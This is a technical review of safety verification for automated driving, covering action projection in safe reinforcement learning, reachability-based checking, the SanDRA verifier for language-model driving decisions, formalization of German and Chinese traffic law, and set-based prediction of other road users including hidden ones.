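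A layer can hide mistakes from the learning algorithm. In the acceleration example, the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² whether the planner proposes 2 or 0 m/s². Both proposals earn the same reward, so training gives the planner no reason to prefer the less dangerous one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. They compare two ways of including projection in training:

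- **The layer belongs to the surroundings.** The learning algorithm observes only the results of the corrected actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each proposal is, and has to learn the effect of the layer from experience.
- **The layer belongs to the planner.** Projection is the planner's last calculation, and training computes gradients through it. In the example, the gradient is zero, because a small change in the proposal does not change the corrected action.

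Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the layer is part of the planner or separate from it. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the layer was part of the planner. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In the example, the correction is 3 m/s² for the first proposal and 1 m/s² for the second. With suitable remedies, making the layer part of the planner worked at least as well as keeping it separate in a range of tasks.

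In the 2022 survey's drone experiments, penalizing unsafe proposals led to the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. But a penalty does not guarantee that a planner will stop proposing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training.

### Projecting a whole trajectory

A planner that only chooses between lanes needs another program to work out the exact motion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff instead train a network that outputs the control inputs for the next two seconds. The verified layer then searches for a trajectory that avoids the predicted sets and ends in an invariably safe state, while minimizing the sum of squared differences between its inputs and the network's. It splits this search into two convex problems, as Pek and Althoff's program does.

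To test the layer on its own, the researchers gave it random inputs in 2,816 highD scenes. The ego vehicle caused no collisions, and it reached its destination in 23.8% of the scenes. In another 16.5%, the layer could not find a safe trajectory along the road from the starting state. Some of these cases may have occurred because the recorded drivers were following other vehicles closely.

Wang and Althoff removed the scenes with no safe start along the road before training the network. With the verified layer, the vehicle caused no collisions and never left the road during training. Without it, the vehicle almost always crashed or left the road during the first third of training.

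Each check took 473 milliseconds on average, but the vehicle was supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds. The prototype was therefore too slow for real driving, although the researchers expect a pure C++ version to be faster.

### SanDRA: checking a language model's decisions

A large language model can interpret a description of a traffic scene, but it may invent facts or misjudge how quickly a car can stop. *SanDRA*, published in October 2025, places a verifier between such a model and the vehicle. The system makes each decision in five steps:

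1. A program describes the scene in words, including the lanes, the weather, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
2. The language model ranks several actions, usually three, from best to worst. Each action combines a speed command with a lane command.
3. The program translates each action into a formula and can add formalized traffic rules to it.
4. Beginning with the highest-ranked action, the program computes the ego vehicle's reachable sets under the formula. If they become empty before the end of the time horizon, it rejects the action and tries the next one.
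5. The vehicle carries out the first action that passes, or a planner looks for a trajectory inside its reachable sets. If no action passes or the language model fails to answer in time, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

Alshiekh and colleagues had already proposed that a learned planner could rank its actions and let the shield pick the highest-ranked safe one. SanDRA's formulas for the commands are short:

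| Command | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) |
| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) |
| Stop | FG(in_standstill) |
| Follow the lane | G(in the current lane) |
| Change to the left or right | FG(in the adjacent lane) |

Here a is the acceleration in m/s². On a finite plan, FG ("eventually always") is true exactly when the condition holds at the last instant. A vehicle counts as in a lane as soon as any part of it overlaps that lane. An action can therefore pass the check for "change to the left" even if the car has only just touched the left lane at the end of the plan.

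In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a German intersection with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user has asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggested, in order, accelerating into the right-hand lane, moving there at constant speed, and slowing down in the current lane. The reachable sets for accelerating became empty after 2.4 seconds because the car in front blocked the remaining space. Moving over at constant speed also failed.

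Slowing down passed verification, even with a set-based prediction of the other vehicles. It failed when the rules on safe distance (R_G1), unnecessary braking (R_G2) and speed limits (R_G3) were added. The ego vehicle was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking hard, so only the fail-safe stop remained.

### What the language model contributes

SanDRA was also tested on 800 recorded urban scenes, where at least one of GPT-4o's three suggested actions passed verification in 99.8% of cases on average. This test was fairly easy because the verifier used the recorded paths of the other vehicles and applied no traffic rules.

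Describing the traffic rules in the language model's prompt made little difference. Fine-tuning the model on highD helped more, and the top-ranked action then passed in over 99% of scenes.

Verification in SanDRA took 0.033 seconds on average. The whole decision took 5.56 seconds with GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds with Qwen3, a smaller model that ran locally. Checking all 12 combinations of commands without a language model was faster than waiting for the language model's answer. SanDRA can therefore find a safe action without the language model, and uses the model to choose among safe actions, for example to suit the user's instructions.

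### Results in simulated motorway traffic

The researchers then used highway-env, a motorway simulator, to compare SanDRA with DiLu, a driving system that also uses a language model but has no formal verification. They tested four lanes with lighter traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. They ran each setting from ten random starting situations, three times each. SanDRA used GPT-4o and made a new decision every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, far more often than GPT-4o could answer on a real road.

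The table lists the results for the three settings in the same order. The distances cover only the runs that the vehicle completed without a collision.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with a fail-safe action | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7% | – | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 m |
| SanDRA, most likely predictions | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3% | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 m |
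| The same, with traffic rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100% | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1% | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 m |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions | 100 / 100 / 100% | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9% | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8% | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 m |

SanDRA's collision rate depended heavily on how the verifier predicted the motion of other vehicles. When the verifier assumed that every other vehicle would hold its speed, SanDRA collided more often than DiLu in the lighter traffic. With set-based predictions, SanDRA never collided, with or without the traffic rules.

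Each run lasted six seconds, so the 90 runs of one version add up to nine minutes of driving. Even if all 90 were independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3% of runs.

The proof does not fully explain the perfect score either. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" command in place of a verified fail-safe trajectory. The set-based check covered only the next 1.6 seconds. It also accepted an action whenever the over-approximated reachable sets were non-empty, which does not prove that a suitable trajectory exists.

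Set-based checking alone reduced the distance only slightly in the lighter traffic, but by about 16% on the five-lane road compared with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules had a larger effect. In the lighter traffic, the distance fell from 113.6 to 85.6 metres, and in all three settings the vehicle took fail-safe actions in about 26% of the time steps.

The researchers explain that most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so it had to brake hard at the start to satisfy R_G1. This is plausible, because 26% of a six-second run is about 1.6 seconds, roughly the length of one braking manoeuvre. Longer runs that begin at a safe distance would show how often the rules trigger fail-safe actions in normal driving. The researchers suggest relaxing the rules or adding trajectory repair to reduce how often these actions occur.

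### Weaker guarantees for the rules than for collisions

SanDRA uses set-based predictions to rule out collisions, but it checks the traffic rules against the most likely predictions. So if the car in front brakes unexpectedly, an action approved under R_G1 can break that rule, even though the ego vehicle avoids a collision.

The results reflect this difference. With set-based predictions and traffic rules, SanDRA avoided every collision but obeyed all three rules in only 20 to 21 of the 30 time steps. It never broke the speed limit. Using set-based predictions for the rules as well would give a stronger guarantee, but the verifier would probably reject more actions.

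The rule on unnecessary braking, R_G2, has another weakness. It allows hard braking if it is justified, and the researchers define every fail-safe action as justified, so fail-safe braking cannot break the rule, whatever caused it. With set-based predictions, adding the traffic rules raised the number of steps that complied with R_G2 from 14–16 to 23–25. Some of this improvement may come from the definition, since the vehicle also performed many more fail-safe actions.

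German law allows a driver to brake hard only for a compelling reason, such as the car in front suddenly stopping. SanDRA can also brake hard because all three of the language model's suggestions failed verification, even if a fourth, unchecked action would have been safe and lawful. R_G2 as formalized here treats braking as justified in both cases, but a court might not accept the second.

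## Whether one formula can stand for a legal text

If a formula does not match the law, proving that a plan satisfies it does not show that the plan is lawful. Critics doubt that a formula can match the law, because many traffic rules are vague on purpose and courts decide how they apply. Formalizers reply that a vehicle has to brake at some particular moment, so its software contains a threshold whether or not anyone has written it down. If the threshold is explicit, other people can inspect it and object.

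### Thresholds for vague words

In interviews for the US Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development*, people who draft and administer traffic codes pointed out that standards of "reasonableness" and "caution" appear throughout traffic law. Courts can also change what a law means without any change to its text, and it is unclear how a database would record this. One interviewee said that "there is no testing a law". Formalization helps a little here, since researchers can run a formula on recorded traffic and see which drivers would have violated it before any vehicle has to obey it.

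Under the Vienna Convention, drivers who must give way may not force others to change speed or direction "abruptly". Suppose a formula counts braking harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. A driver who forces another to brake at 1.9 m/s² would then comply with the rule, and one who forces braking at 2.1 m/s² would violate it, though a court would hardly decide a case on that difference.

However, a reader can compare an explicit number with other rules. The German intersection formulas require a vehicle to stop at a yellow light if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². A vehicle that obeys by braking at 3 m/s² would be braking abruptly by the first standard. If the same threshold defined the hard braking that German law forbids, the formula would have to include a yellow light as a compelling reason. A reader can find this conflict by comparing two numbers, which is much harder when the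 thresholds are implicit in a trained network.

Sometimes the courts have already supplied a definition. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, studied German dual carriageways. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and court rulings put the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues used this value for cars too, because they found no other. Court rulings also treat passing a vehicle as overtaking, even if the driver never returns to the original lane. Rizaldi and colleagues had defined overtaking as the complete manoeuvre, including the return, so passing a car and staying in the new lane would not count.

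For other terms, there is no ruling to follow. German drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but no official density value exists for automated vehicles. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 metres. On a two-lane carriageway, that puts nine vehicles in about 80 metres of lane, or about nine metres per vehicle, including its own length. That is a traffic jam, and the StVO exception is probably meant to apply at lower densities too.

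Developers can also derive thresholds from how people drive. Manas and colleagues describe a study that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another group tolerates speeds up to 5% above the limit, to match how the limit is enforced. This resembles how a court judges what is reasonable, but a threshold based on ordinary driving could make a common violation count as lawful.

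### Written and unwritten exceptions

Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a condition and a duty, look for exceptions elsewhere in the law, and add each exception to the condition with a "not" in front. The German ban on passing on the right has exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, although the last one does not cover motorways. The printed condition is:

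```
¬div_lane ∧ ¬acc_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬built_up ∨ motorway
```

"And" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so the condition is true everywhere on a motorway, and the ban applies even in an acceleration lane or a traffic jam. Brackets around the last two terms would restore the exceptions.

In 2023, Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, treated exceptions as a layer on top of a base rule. They work at Freie Universität Berlin and Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. Their base rule requires a vehicle at a red light to stop before the line. The exception lets it cross the line to make way for an emergency vehicle, and they add it as an alternative to the original duty:

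```
G( at_intersection(ego) ∧ at_traffic_light(ego, red)
   ⇒ ( in_front(stop_line, ego) ∧ stop(ego) )
   ∨ ( in_behind(priority_vehicle, ego) ∧ cross_stop_line(ego) ) )
```

Manas and Paschke tested this on two versions of a CommonRoad scenario. In one, the ego vehicle crosses the line to let the emergency vehicle through. In the other, it stays put and blocks the way, which they class as a violation. But a vehicle that waits at the line satisfies the printed formula, because it meets the first alternative. The formula permits crossing but does not require it, so the duty to make way needs a separate formula. The printed version also omits any test for a siren or blue light, which they say one might have to add, and it does not require caution towards crossing traffic.

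Deontic logic can directly express the difference between "may cross" and "must cross". Manas and Paschke mention that other researchers have used it for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia.

Some exceptions are harder to capture because the law does not list them. Manas and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that cautiously crosses a solid line to pass a stalled car. A program would need a test for "stalled", but for the first few seconds a broken-down car looks the same as a stopped delivery van or the last car in a queue at a red light. If the test is too loose, the ego vehicle will drive past the queue on the wrong side of the road, and if it is too strict, the vehicle will wait behind the broken-down car.

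The practitioners whom FHWA interviewed added that people sometimes accept breaches of traffic rules, for example when traffic must pass an accident. The police direct the drivers, or the drivers work it out among themselves. Nobody can list all these situations in advance, so a manoeuvre will occasionally violate the formula even though a court would excuse it.

### Rules that cannot both be satisfied

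Two formulas can each be a fair reading of the law and together leave the vehicle with no lawful plan. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s when a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s cuts in 30 metres ahead. Under R_G1, the ego vehicle has three seconds to restore a safe distance, but a second rule forbids braking harder than 2 m/s².

| Constant braking | Speed after 3 s | Gap after 3 s | Gap that R_G1 requires |
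|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 24 m/s | 9 m | 17 m |
| 2.7 m/s² | 21.9 m/s | 12.2 m | 11.5 m |

The ego vehicle has to brake at about 2.7 m/s² to restore the distance in time, which counts as hard braking, so it cannot obey both rules. This conflict comes from the chosen numbers and would disappear if "hard" braking began at 3 m/s². The statute already provides an exception, because it forbids hard braking only "without a compelling reason".

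If a formalizer counts any shortfall in following distance as a compelling reason to brake hard, the vehicle could brake at full force for being ten centimetres too close, whatever is behind it. Choosing the stricter reading of each rule does not help either, because a larger required gap calls for harder braking, while a stricter limit on braking makes the gap harder to restore.

Other conflicts are in the statute itself. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. Where a lane ends, however, drivers in the next lane must let merging vehicles in, alternating one by one. Esterle and colleagues consider these duties contradictory because the StVO does not make the second an exception to the first. They note that a merging driver may not force their way in and that courts often divide the blame after a collision. A true-or-false formula for each driver can show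 that both broke a rule, but not how much each contributed to the collision.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, settle conflicts between Chinese traffic rules with a fixed order of priority. Distance rules have priority 4, right of way 3, speed 2 and other behaviour 1. The program multiplies a rule's priority by about 0.61 if the rule applies only during a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The right-of-way rule against moving into an unsafe lane therefore falls to 1.8, below the general speed limit at 2, even though the researchers describe right of way as the second most important category. This reversal rarely matters because one rule limits speed and the other sideways position, so a vehicle can usually obey both.

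On recorded Chinese traffic, their method raised the share of compliant vehicles from 13.85% to 84.46%. The recordings came from congested roads, and the researchers doubled all speeds and distances before the test, so the lower figure does not measure how Chinese drivers behave.

### LawBreaker and Chinese traffic law

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used formalized law in *LawBreaker* to look for faults in driving software. Their language, based on STL, describes traffic from the driver's point of view, with variables such as "traffic light ahead" and "vehicle with priority ahead", so the same formula works on any map. They could express 57 of the 60 Chinese rules relevant to automated vehicles. The exceptions include a duty to obey ferry staff, which they found too vague. They could test only 24 rules, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

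LawBreaker first lists the different ways to break each rule. If the rule is "whenever A or B is true, C must be true", one way is A without C and another is B without C. The program then generates traffic scenes, uses robustness to measure how close each comes to one of these violations, and combines and varies the closest scenes.

Sun and colleagues tested a 2019 and a 2020 version of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The software violated 14 of the laws, and 173 test scenes also ended in an accident. The newer version, which used a deep-learning model for its decisions, drove more aggressively and accounted for 96 of these accidents. Both versions received exact data about their surroundings, so faulty perception does not explain the results.

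Some of the violations depend on how the researchers read the law. Article 38 allows vehicles to continue at a yellow light if they have already crossed the stop line, but the formula requires them to be moving within two time steps, a period that the researchers chose and that users can change. Likewise, a car that hesitates at a green light breaks the formula, although the article only permits it to go. This doubt does not apply to the more dangerous violations, such as driving fast in heavy rain or fog.

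### What transfers between countries

Ma and colleagues argue that traffic laws almost everywhere restrict the same four things: speed, distance, right of way and behaviour such as overtaking. Predicates for positions and movements, such as "is behind" or "is in the same lane", should therefore work in many countries. Sun and colleagues also translated Singapore's traffic laws into their formal language. Their priority predicates have a setting for which side the driver sits on, so they can be adapted to driving on the left.

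The limits that a vehicle must respect transfer much less well:

| Situation | Formula for German law | Formula for Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead, both at 108 km/h | about 11 m (R_G1) | 100 m (Ma and colleagues) |
| Speed advantage when overtaking | 10 km/h (Esterle and colleagues) | 15 m/s, or 54 km/h (Ma and colleagues) |
| Light turns yellow 3 m before the stop line, at 50 km/h | may continue (intersection rules) | must slow almost to a standstill within three time steps (Sun and colleagues) |

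The Chinese distance rule requires a gap of 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres at or below that speed, so a car 60 metres behind another at 101 km/h can comply by slowing down by 1 km/h. The overtaking value may be a misprint for 15 km/h, since a car would otherwise need to reach 134 km/h to overtake a lorry travelling at 80. In the yellow-light case, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so a vehicle that followed the Chinese formula would stop beyond the line.

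Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas for German traffic rules to recordings from Germany and China. They changed only one parameter, the distance from the end of a lane at which the merging rule begins to apply, from 55 metres for Germany to 20 metres for China. More vehicles broke the rule on speed advantage in the Chinese recordings, which the researchers attribute to either different regulations or different traffic. The test shows that the program can run on foreign data, but it does not show that the Chinese drivers broke Chinese law.

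Sometimes even the structure of the formula has to change. Most US states allow a right turn at a red light, while some other countries forbid it. Both rules can use the same predicates for the light and the turn, but they lead to opposite results. For British roads, Manas and colleagues mention a proposal for a "Digital Highway Code" based on timed automata, which are automata with clocks.

### Translating rules with language models

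A language model could do part of the manual work by drafting formulas for experts to check before any vehicle uses them. It can also interpret the law during the drive. In one system that Manas and colleagues describe, a search program finds the regulations for the current scene and a language model explains what they require, for example that the vehicle must stop for a school bus with flashing lights.

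The typical errors are invented rules, misread exceptions and inconsistent conclusions. Manas and colleagues give no error rates for them, but even a low rate would matter in a large collection of rules. A model with a 95% chance of translating each rule correctly would get five or six of 111 rules wrong on average. If its errors were independent, the chance that it got all 111 right would be about 0.3%.

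Such a rate is difficult to measure. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, and replacing a single "and" with "or" can reverse a verdict. Comparing the formulas' results on recorded traffic is more informative, but only if the recordings contain the relevant situations. Two different rules against reversing would give the same result for every vehicle in the German motorway data, because no vehicle reversed.

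Manas and colleagues consider it safer for legal experts to write rules in a restricted form of English, which an ordinary program then converts into MTL. The program always converts the same sentence into the same formula, so reviewers can concentrate on the sentence. Better language models would reduce translation errors, but they could not supply numbers that the law leaves unspecified.

### Who could approve a formula

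Researchers can consult lawyers when writing formulas, but the formulas do not bind a court. No traffic authority appears to have published a temporal-logic formula as the official reading of one of its rules. Some of Ma's co-authors work at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, but their thresholds are research results with no legal force.

The United States has started by cataloguing the legal texts. The prototype database in FHWA's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (2023) sorts regulations by jurisdiction and driving situation, such as turning right on red. A vehicle can look up which rules apply at its location, but the database does not convert them into formulas. FHWA suggests that one person create each record, a second validate it and a third approve it. The same division of work would suit formulas, because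 the person who wrote a condition easily overlooks a missing bracket.

Even this more modest project depends on cooperation that did not exist in late 2024. *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024) outlines how legislators' staff, road agencies, police and manufacturers could agree on a common data format and later hand it to a standards organization. It describes this process as hypothetical and reports that these groups were not yet working together on a specification.

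An authority could keep the statute and declare that any vehicle satisfying a formula has met the legal duty, leaving all other cases to the courts. Developers would then have a fixed standard to design for, and a judge could still excuse a vehicle that crossed a solid line to get past an accident.

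## Whether other road users can be assumed to obey the rules

Online verification covers everything that other road users could lawfully do, so its proof holds only if they obey the law. Researchers accept this condition because a car can reach almost any nearby point within a few seconds. A forecast that included all these points would soon cover the road and leave the ego vehicle no safe path.

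Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². Its possible positions along the road span 5 metres after one second, 20 metres after two and 45 metres after three. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it can also cross the centre line in less than 0.6 seconds.

Koschi concludes that an ego vehicle that allowed for every movement other road users could physically make could not even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road. As a compromise between predicting all of these movements and predicting only the most likely ones, Koschi includes every movement that both physics and the traffic rules allow. These include emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving through a town at 120 km/h.

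### How SPOT predicts lawful behaviour

*SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff) presents an open-source program of the same name that computes such set-based predictions. The program starts with the places a vehicle could physically reach and removes those that a law-abiding driver could not reach. The following table applies two of these restrictions to the car from the example, which now drives in a 30 km/h zone. SPOT allows for speeding, by default up to 20% above the limit. In this zone that is 36 km/h, the car's present speed. Positions are in metres from the starting point.

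| Time | Physical limits only | Without reversing | Also within the speed limit plus 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 to 12.5 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 7.5 to 10 |
| 2 s | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 20 |
| 3 s | 7.5 to 52.5 | 10 to 52.5 | 10 to 30 |

Further cuts depend on the road and on the ego vehicle:

- A car may change lanes, but only into a lane with the same direction of travel. This keeps oncoming cars out of the ego vehicle's lane.
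- A car in a neighbouring lane may not pull in too close to the ego vehicle, so SPOT removes the area directly in front of the ego vehicle from that car's set.
- At an intersection, a car that has to give way stays out of the area where the lanes cross. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, added this cut, which requires data on who currently has priority.

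A safe-distance formula sets the length of the area in the second cut. If the ego vehicle drives at 33 m/s and the other car at 27 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the area is about 32 metres long for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, the default in the 2020 version, it is more than 55 metres long. The prediction would then exclude a car that pulls in 40 metres ahead, which it would include with the shorter reaction time.

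The shorter reaction time is the cautious choice here, whereas the longer one would be in the ego vehicle's own safe-distance rule. A strict reading of a rule makes the ego vehicle more careful when the rule applies to the ego vehicle, but less careful when the rule applies to others, because it shrinks their predicted sets. Leaving out a rule for other drivers only enlarges their predicted sets, so it does not weaken the proof.

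SPOT over-approximates the exact set with several simple models, each of which ignores most of the limits. One treats the car as a point with limited acceleration and ignores the road. Another limits the car's speed and engine power along the lane but lets it be anywhere across the lane. In this model, the car follows the inside edge of each bend and jumps instantly to the other edge when the bend changes direction, so no real car could get further. SPOT keeps only the overlap of the models' sets, which contains everything the real car could lawfully do because each set does.

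### Separate rules for pedestrians

Pedestrians can turn on the spot and often ignore traffic rules. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, limit their speed to 2 m/s and their acceleration to 0.6 m/s², and take four rules from the Vienna Convention. The prediction at first keeps pedestrians on pavements and on crossings where they have priority. If a pedestrian doesn't keep to a rule, it adds a limited part of the road:

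| Rule | Area added after a violation |
|---|---|
| Use a crossing only with priority | The whole crossing |
| Do not step onto the road elsewhere | The area within the pedestrian's stopping distance |
| Do not cross the road elsewhere | A corridor 2 metres wide, straight across the road |
| Do not walk along the road | A strip 1 metre wide at the edge |

The program can drop the second rule before the pedestrian breaks it. Someone who walks towards the kerb at 1.5 m/s and slows down at 0.6 m/s² needs about 1.9 metres to stop. If the kerb is only one metre away, this person cannot avoid stepping onto the road, so the prediction already includes that step.

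Koschi and colleagues tested the limits on speed and acceleration against recordings of 11 pedestrians, made from a moving car. Every recorded position lay inside the predicted sets, which extended two seconds ahead. The test did not include the four traffic rules, so it provides no evidence that pedestrians obey them.

### Dropping an assumption after a violation

In every planning cycle, SPOT compares each road user's measured state with the assumptions about that road user. If a driver is doing 80 km/h where the limit is 50, the 2020 version raises that driver's permitted speed to 85 km/h. If a car appears in a lane for oncoming traffic, the program lets that car use any lane. All other road users keep their original limits. If a car has started to cut in, the program also drops the restriction on pulling in too close and predicts the car's movement in the ego vehicle's lane.

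The wider set protects the ego vehicle against whatever the offender does next, but the first violation may itself cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car, both 1.8 metres wide, drive at 15 m/s in the middle of their 3.5-metre lanes. When they are 25 metres apart, the other car swerves towards the ego vehicle with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². It crosses the centre line after 0.58 seconds and hits the ego vehicle after 0.82 seconds.

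Even if the program detects the violation at the instant the car crosses the line, only 0.24 seconds remain. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, as in Pek and Althoff's driving experiments, the ego vehicle would not have begun to respond by then. An earlier warning would require the program to allow for violations by cars that are still in their own lane, and the ego vehicle could then hardly pass any of them.

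### Road users hidden from view

In October 2023 a driverless Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco collided with a car that had been hidden behind a city bus. Four months later another Waymo car there struck a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite these cases and a third in Phoenix as evidence that motion planners must account for road users that the car's sensors cannot detect. The three collisions caused only minor injuries.

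Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, place a virtual vehicle wherever the edge of the sensors' view crosses a relevant lane. Its speed can be anything from zero to slightly above the limit, so its predicted set covers any car that might emerge there at those speeds. They leave out lanes whose traffic has to give way to the ego vehicle.

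Koschi and Althoff call such vehicles phantoms and add phantom cyclists, pedestrians and stationary obstacles. In one simulated intersection, where the sensors reached 33 metres and other traffic blocked part of the view, their program created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. A stationary phantom in the ego vehicle's lane means the vehicle must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

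Phantoms make a vehicle very cautious if the program assumes at every instant that a car could shoot out at full speed. Human drivers remember what they saw a moment ago. Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, give the program a similar memory:

1. When an area first becomes hidden, the program fills it with every possible combination of position and speed, divided into small rectangles.
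2. At each time step, it moves and enlarges the rectangles according to the acceleration limits. It merges similar ones to save computing time.
3. It deletes every rectangle that now lies in view, because the sensors would have detected a car there.

Suppose a parked lorry hides 10 metres of road. The speed limit is 13 m/s, a car can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the ego vehicle can see both ends of the hidden stretch. If nothing emerges for two seconds, a car still inside can be travelling at 8 m/s at most (ignoring its length), because a faster car would already have come out. To reach 8 m/s, it would have entered the stretch at 2 m/s, accelerated throughout and covered exactly 10 metres.

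Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles with random accelerations in three scenes, and the rectangles covered all the vehicles that remained hidden. The simulated vehicles stayed within the acceleration limits that the method assumes, so the test supports the calculation but not the choice of limits. Tracking helps less when the hidden road continues beyond the sensors' range, because new cars can enter it unseen at any permitted speed.

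Nyberg and colleagues let the planner account for hidden traffic in advance. Their simulated ego vehicle approaches a crest at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, but its view shrinks from 50 to 15 metres. It brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. To be able to stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

They compared three planners. The first did not account for hidden traffic and could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. The second was the same planner with a safety check, which triggered emergency braking after about two seconds, whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, the vehicle then accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again. The third planner considered only plans from which the vehicle could still stop for a hidden car. It slowed down early and needed no intervention.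 These results come from a single scene in one lane, with perfect detection of everything in view.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a related idea to a four-way intersection with a blocked view. Its planner computes two trajectories from the same starting state, one to explore the intersection and one as a fallback.

All these methods assume that hidden road users obey the rules, apart from slight speeding. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (Trentin, Medina-Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sets with probabilities to avoid excessive caution, but makes the same assumption. This assumption is riskier for hidden traffic than for visible traffic, because the program can measure that a visible car is speeding and widen its prediction, but cannot do so for a car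 behind a bus.

### Results from four drives near Munich

Koschi and Althoff tested their prediction method in March 2019 on public roads between Unterschleißheim and Munich. A BMW 7 Series drove a 17-kilometre route four times, on urban and rural roads with speed limits of 30 to 100 km/h. The prediction ran in the car, but the planner ran afterwards on the recorded data because the authorities had not yet approved its use on the road.

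Over 29,818 planning steps, the program made 163,715 predictions for detected road users, about five or six per step. It also recorded how often it had to relax an assumption:

| Assumption | Predictions affected | Average value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.5 m/s² |
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20% | 0.21% | 43% |
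| Motor vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% | – |
| Motor vehicles keep to permitted lanes and the road | 2.27% | – |
| Cyclists keep to permitted lanes and the road | 31.07% | – |
| Pedestrians accelerate at up to 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.2 m/s² |
| Pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s | 5.83% | 3.4 m/s |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to inaccurate measurements or gaps in the map. For instance, the map sometimes contained no lane for cyclists, so the high figure for them does not mean that a third rode illegally. Other cases were real violations. Koschi and Althoff consider their initial values reasonable because the new values were only slightly higher on average. This is hard to accept for pedestrians because their average acceleration limit more than doubled, although 0.5 m/s² of the increase is a margin that the program adds to each measurement.

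The table leaves out two assumptions that matter greatly for crashes. The program had no data on who had priority during the drives, so the test could not measure how often other drivers failed to give way. The results also omit how often a car pulled in too close to the ego vehicle.

The planner found a safe trajectory in all but a few situations. In one of the failures, because the priority data was missing, the program had to assume that an oncoming car could turn across the ego vehicle's lane at any time. The map also had no lane for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle, so the program could assume a limit only on the cyclist's acceleration. With fewer rules to restrict them, the two predicted sets together covered so much of the road that no safe way forward remained.

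### Blame and harm

Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee that assumes other road users obey the law is better than no guarantee, which is what most probabilistic methods offer. If a driver cuts in unlawfully and the ego vehicle cannot escape, they hold that driver solely responsible. Orzechowski and colleagues also use blame to justify excluding hidden cars that are driving far above the speed limit.

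However, a collision can injure a cyclist or the car's passengers no matter who was at fault. Unlawful driving is also common. Only about 37% of the vehicles in the German motorway study obeyed all eight formalized rules. Many of those violations do not affect the prediction, because a driver who follows a third car too closely or slightly exceeds the speed limit stays inside the predicted set. Mistakes over priority are more serious, because they are a common cause of accidents in Germany and a prediction based on every driver giving way excludes them until they happen.

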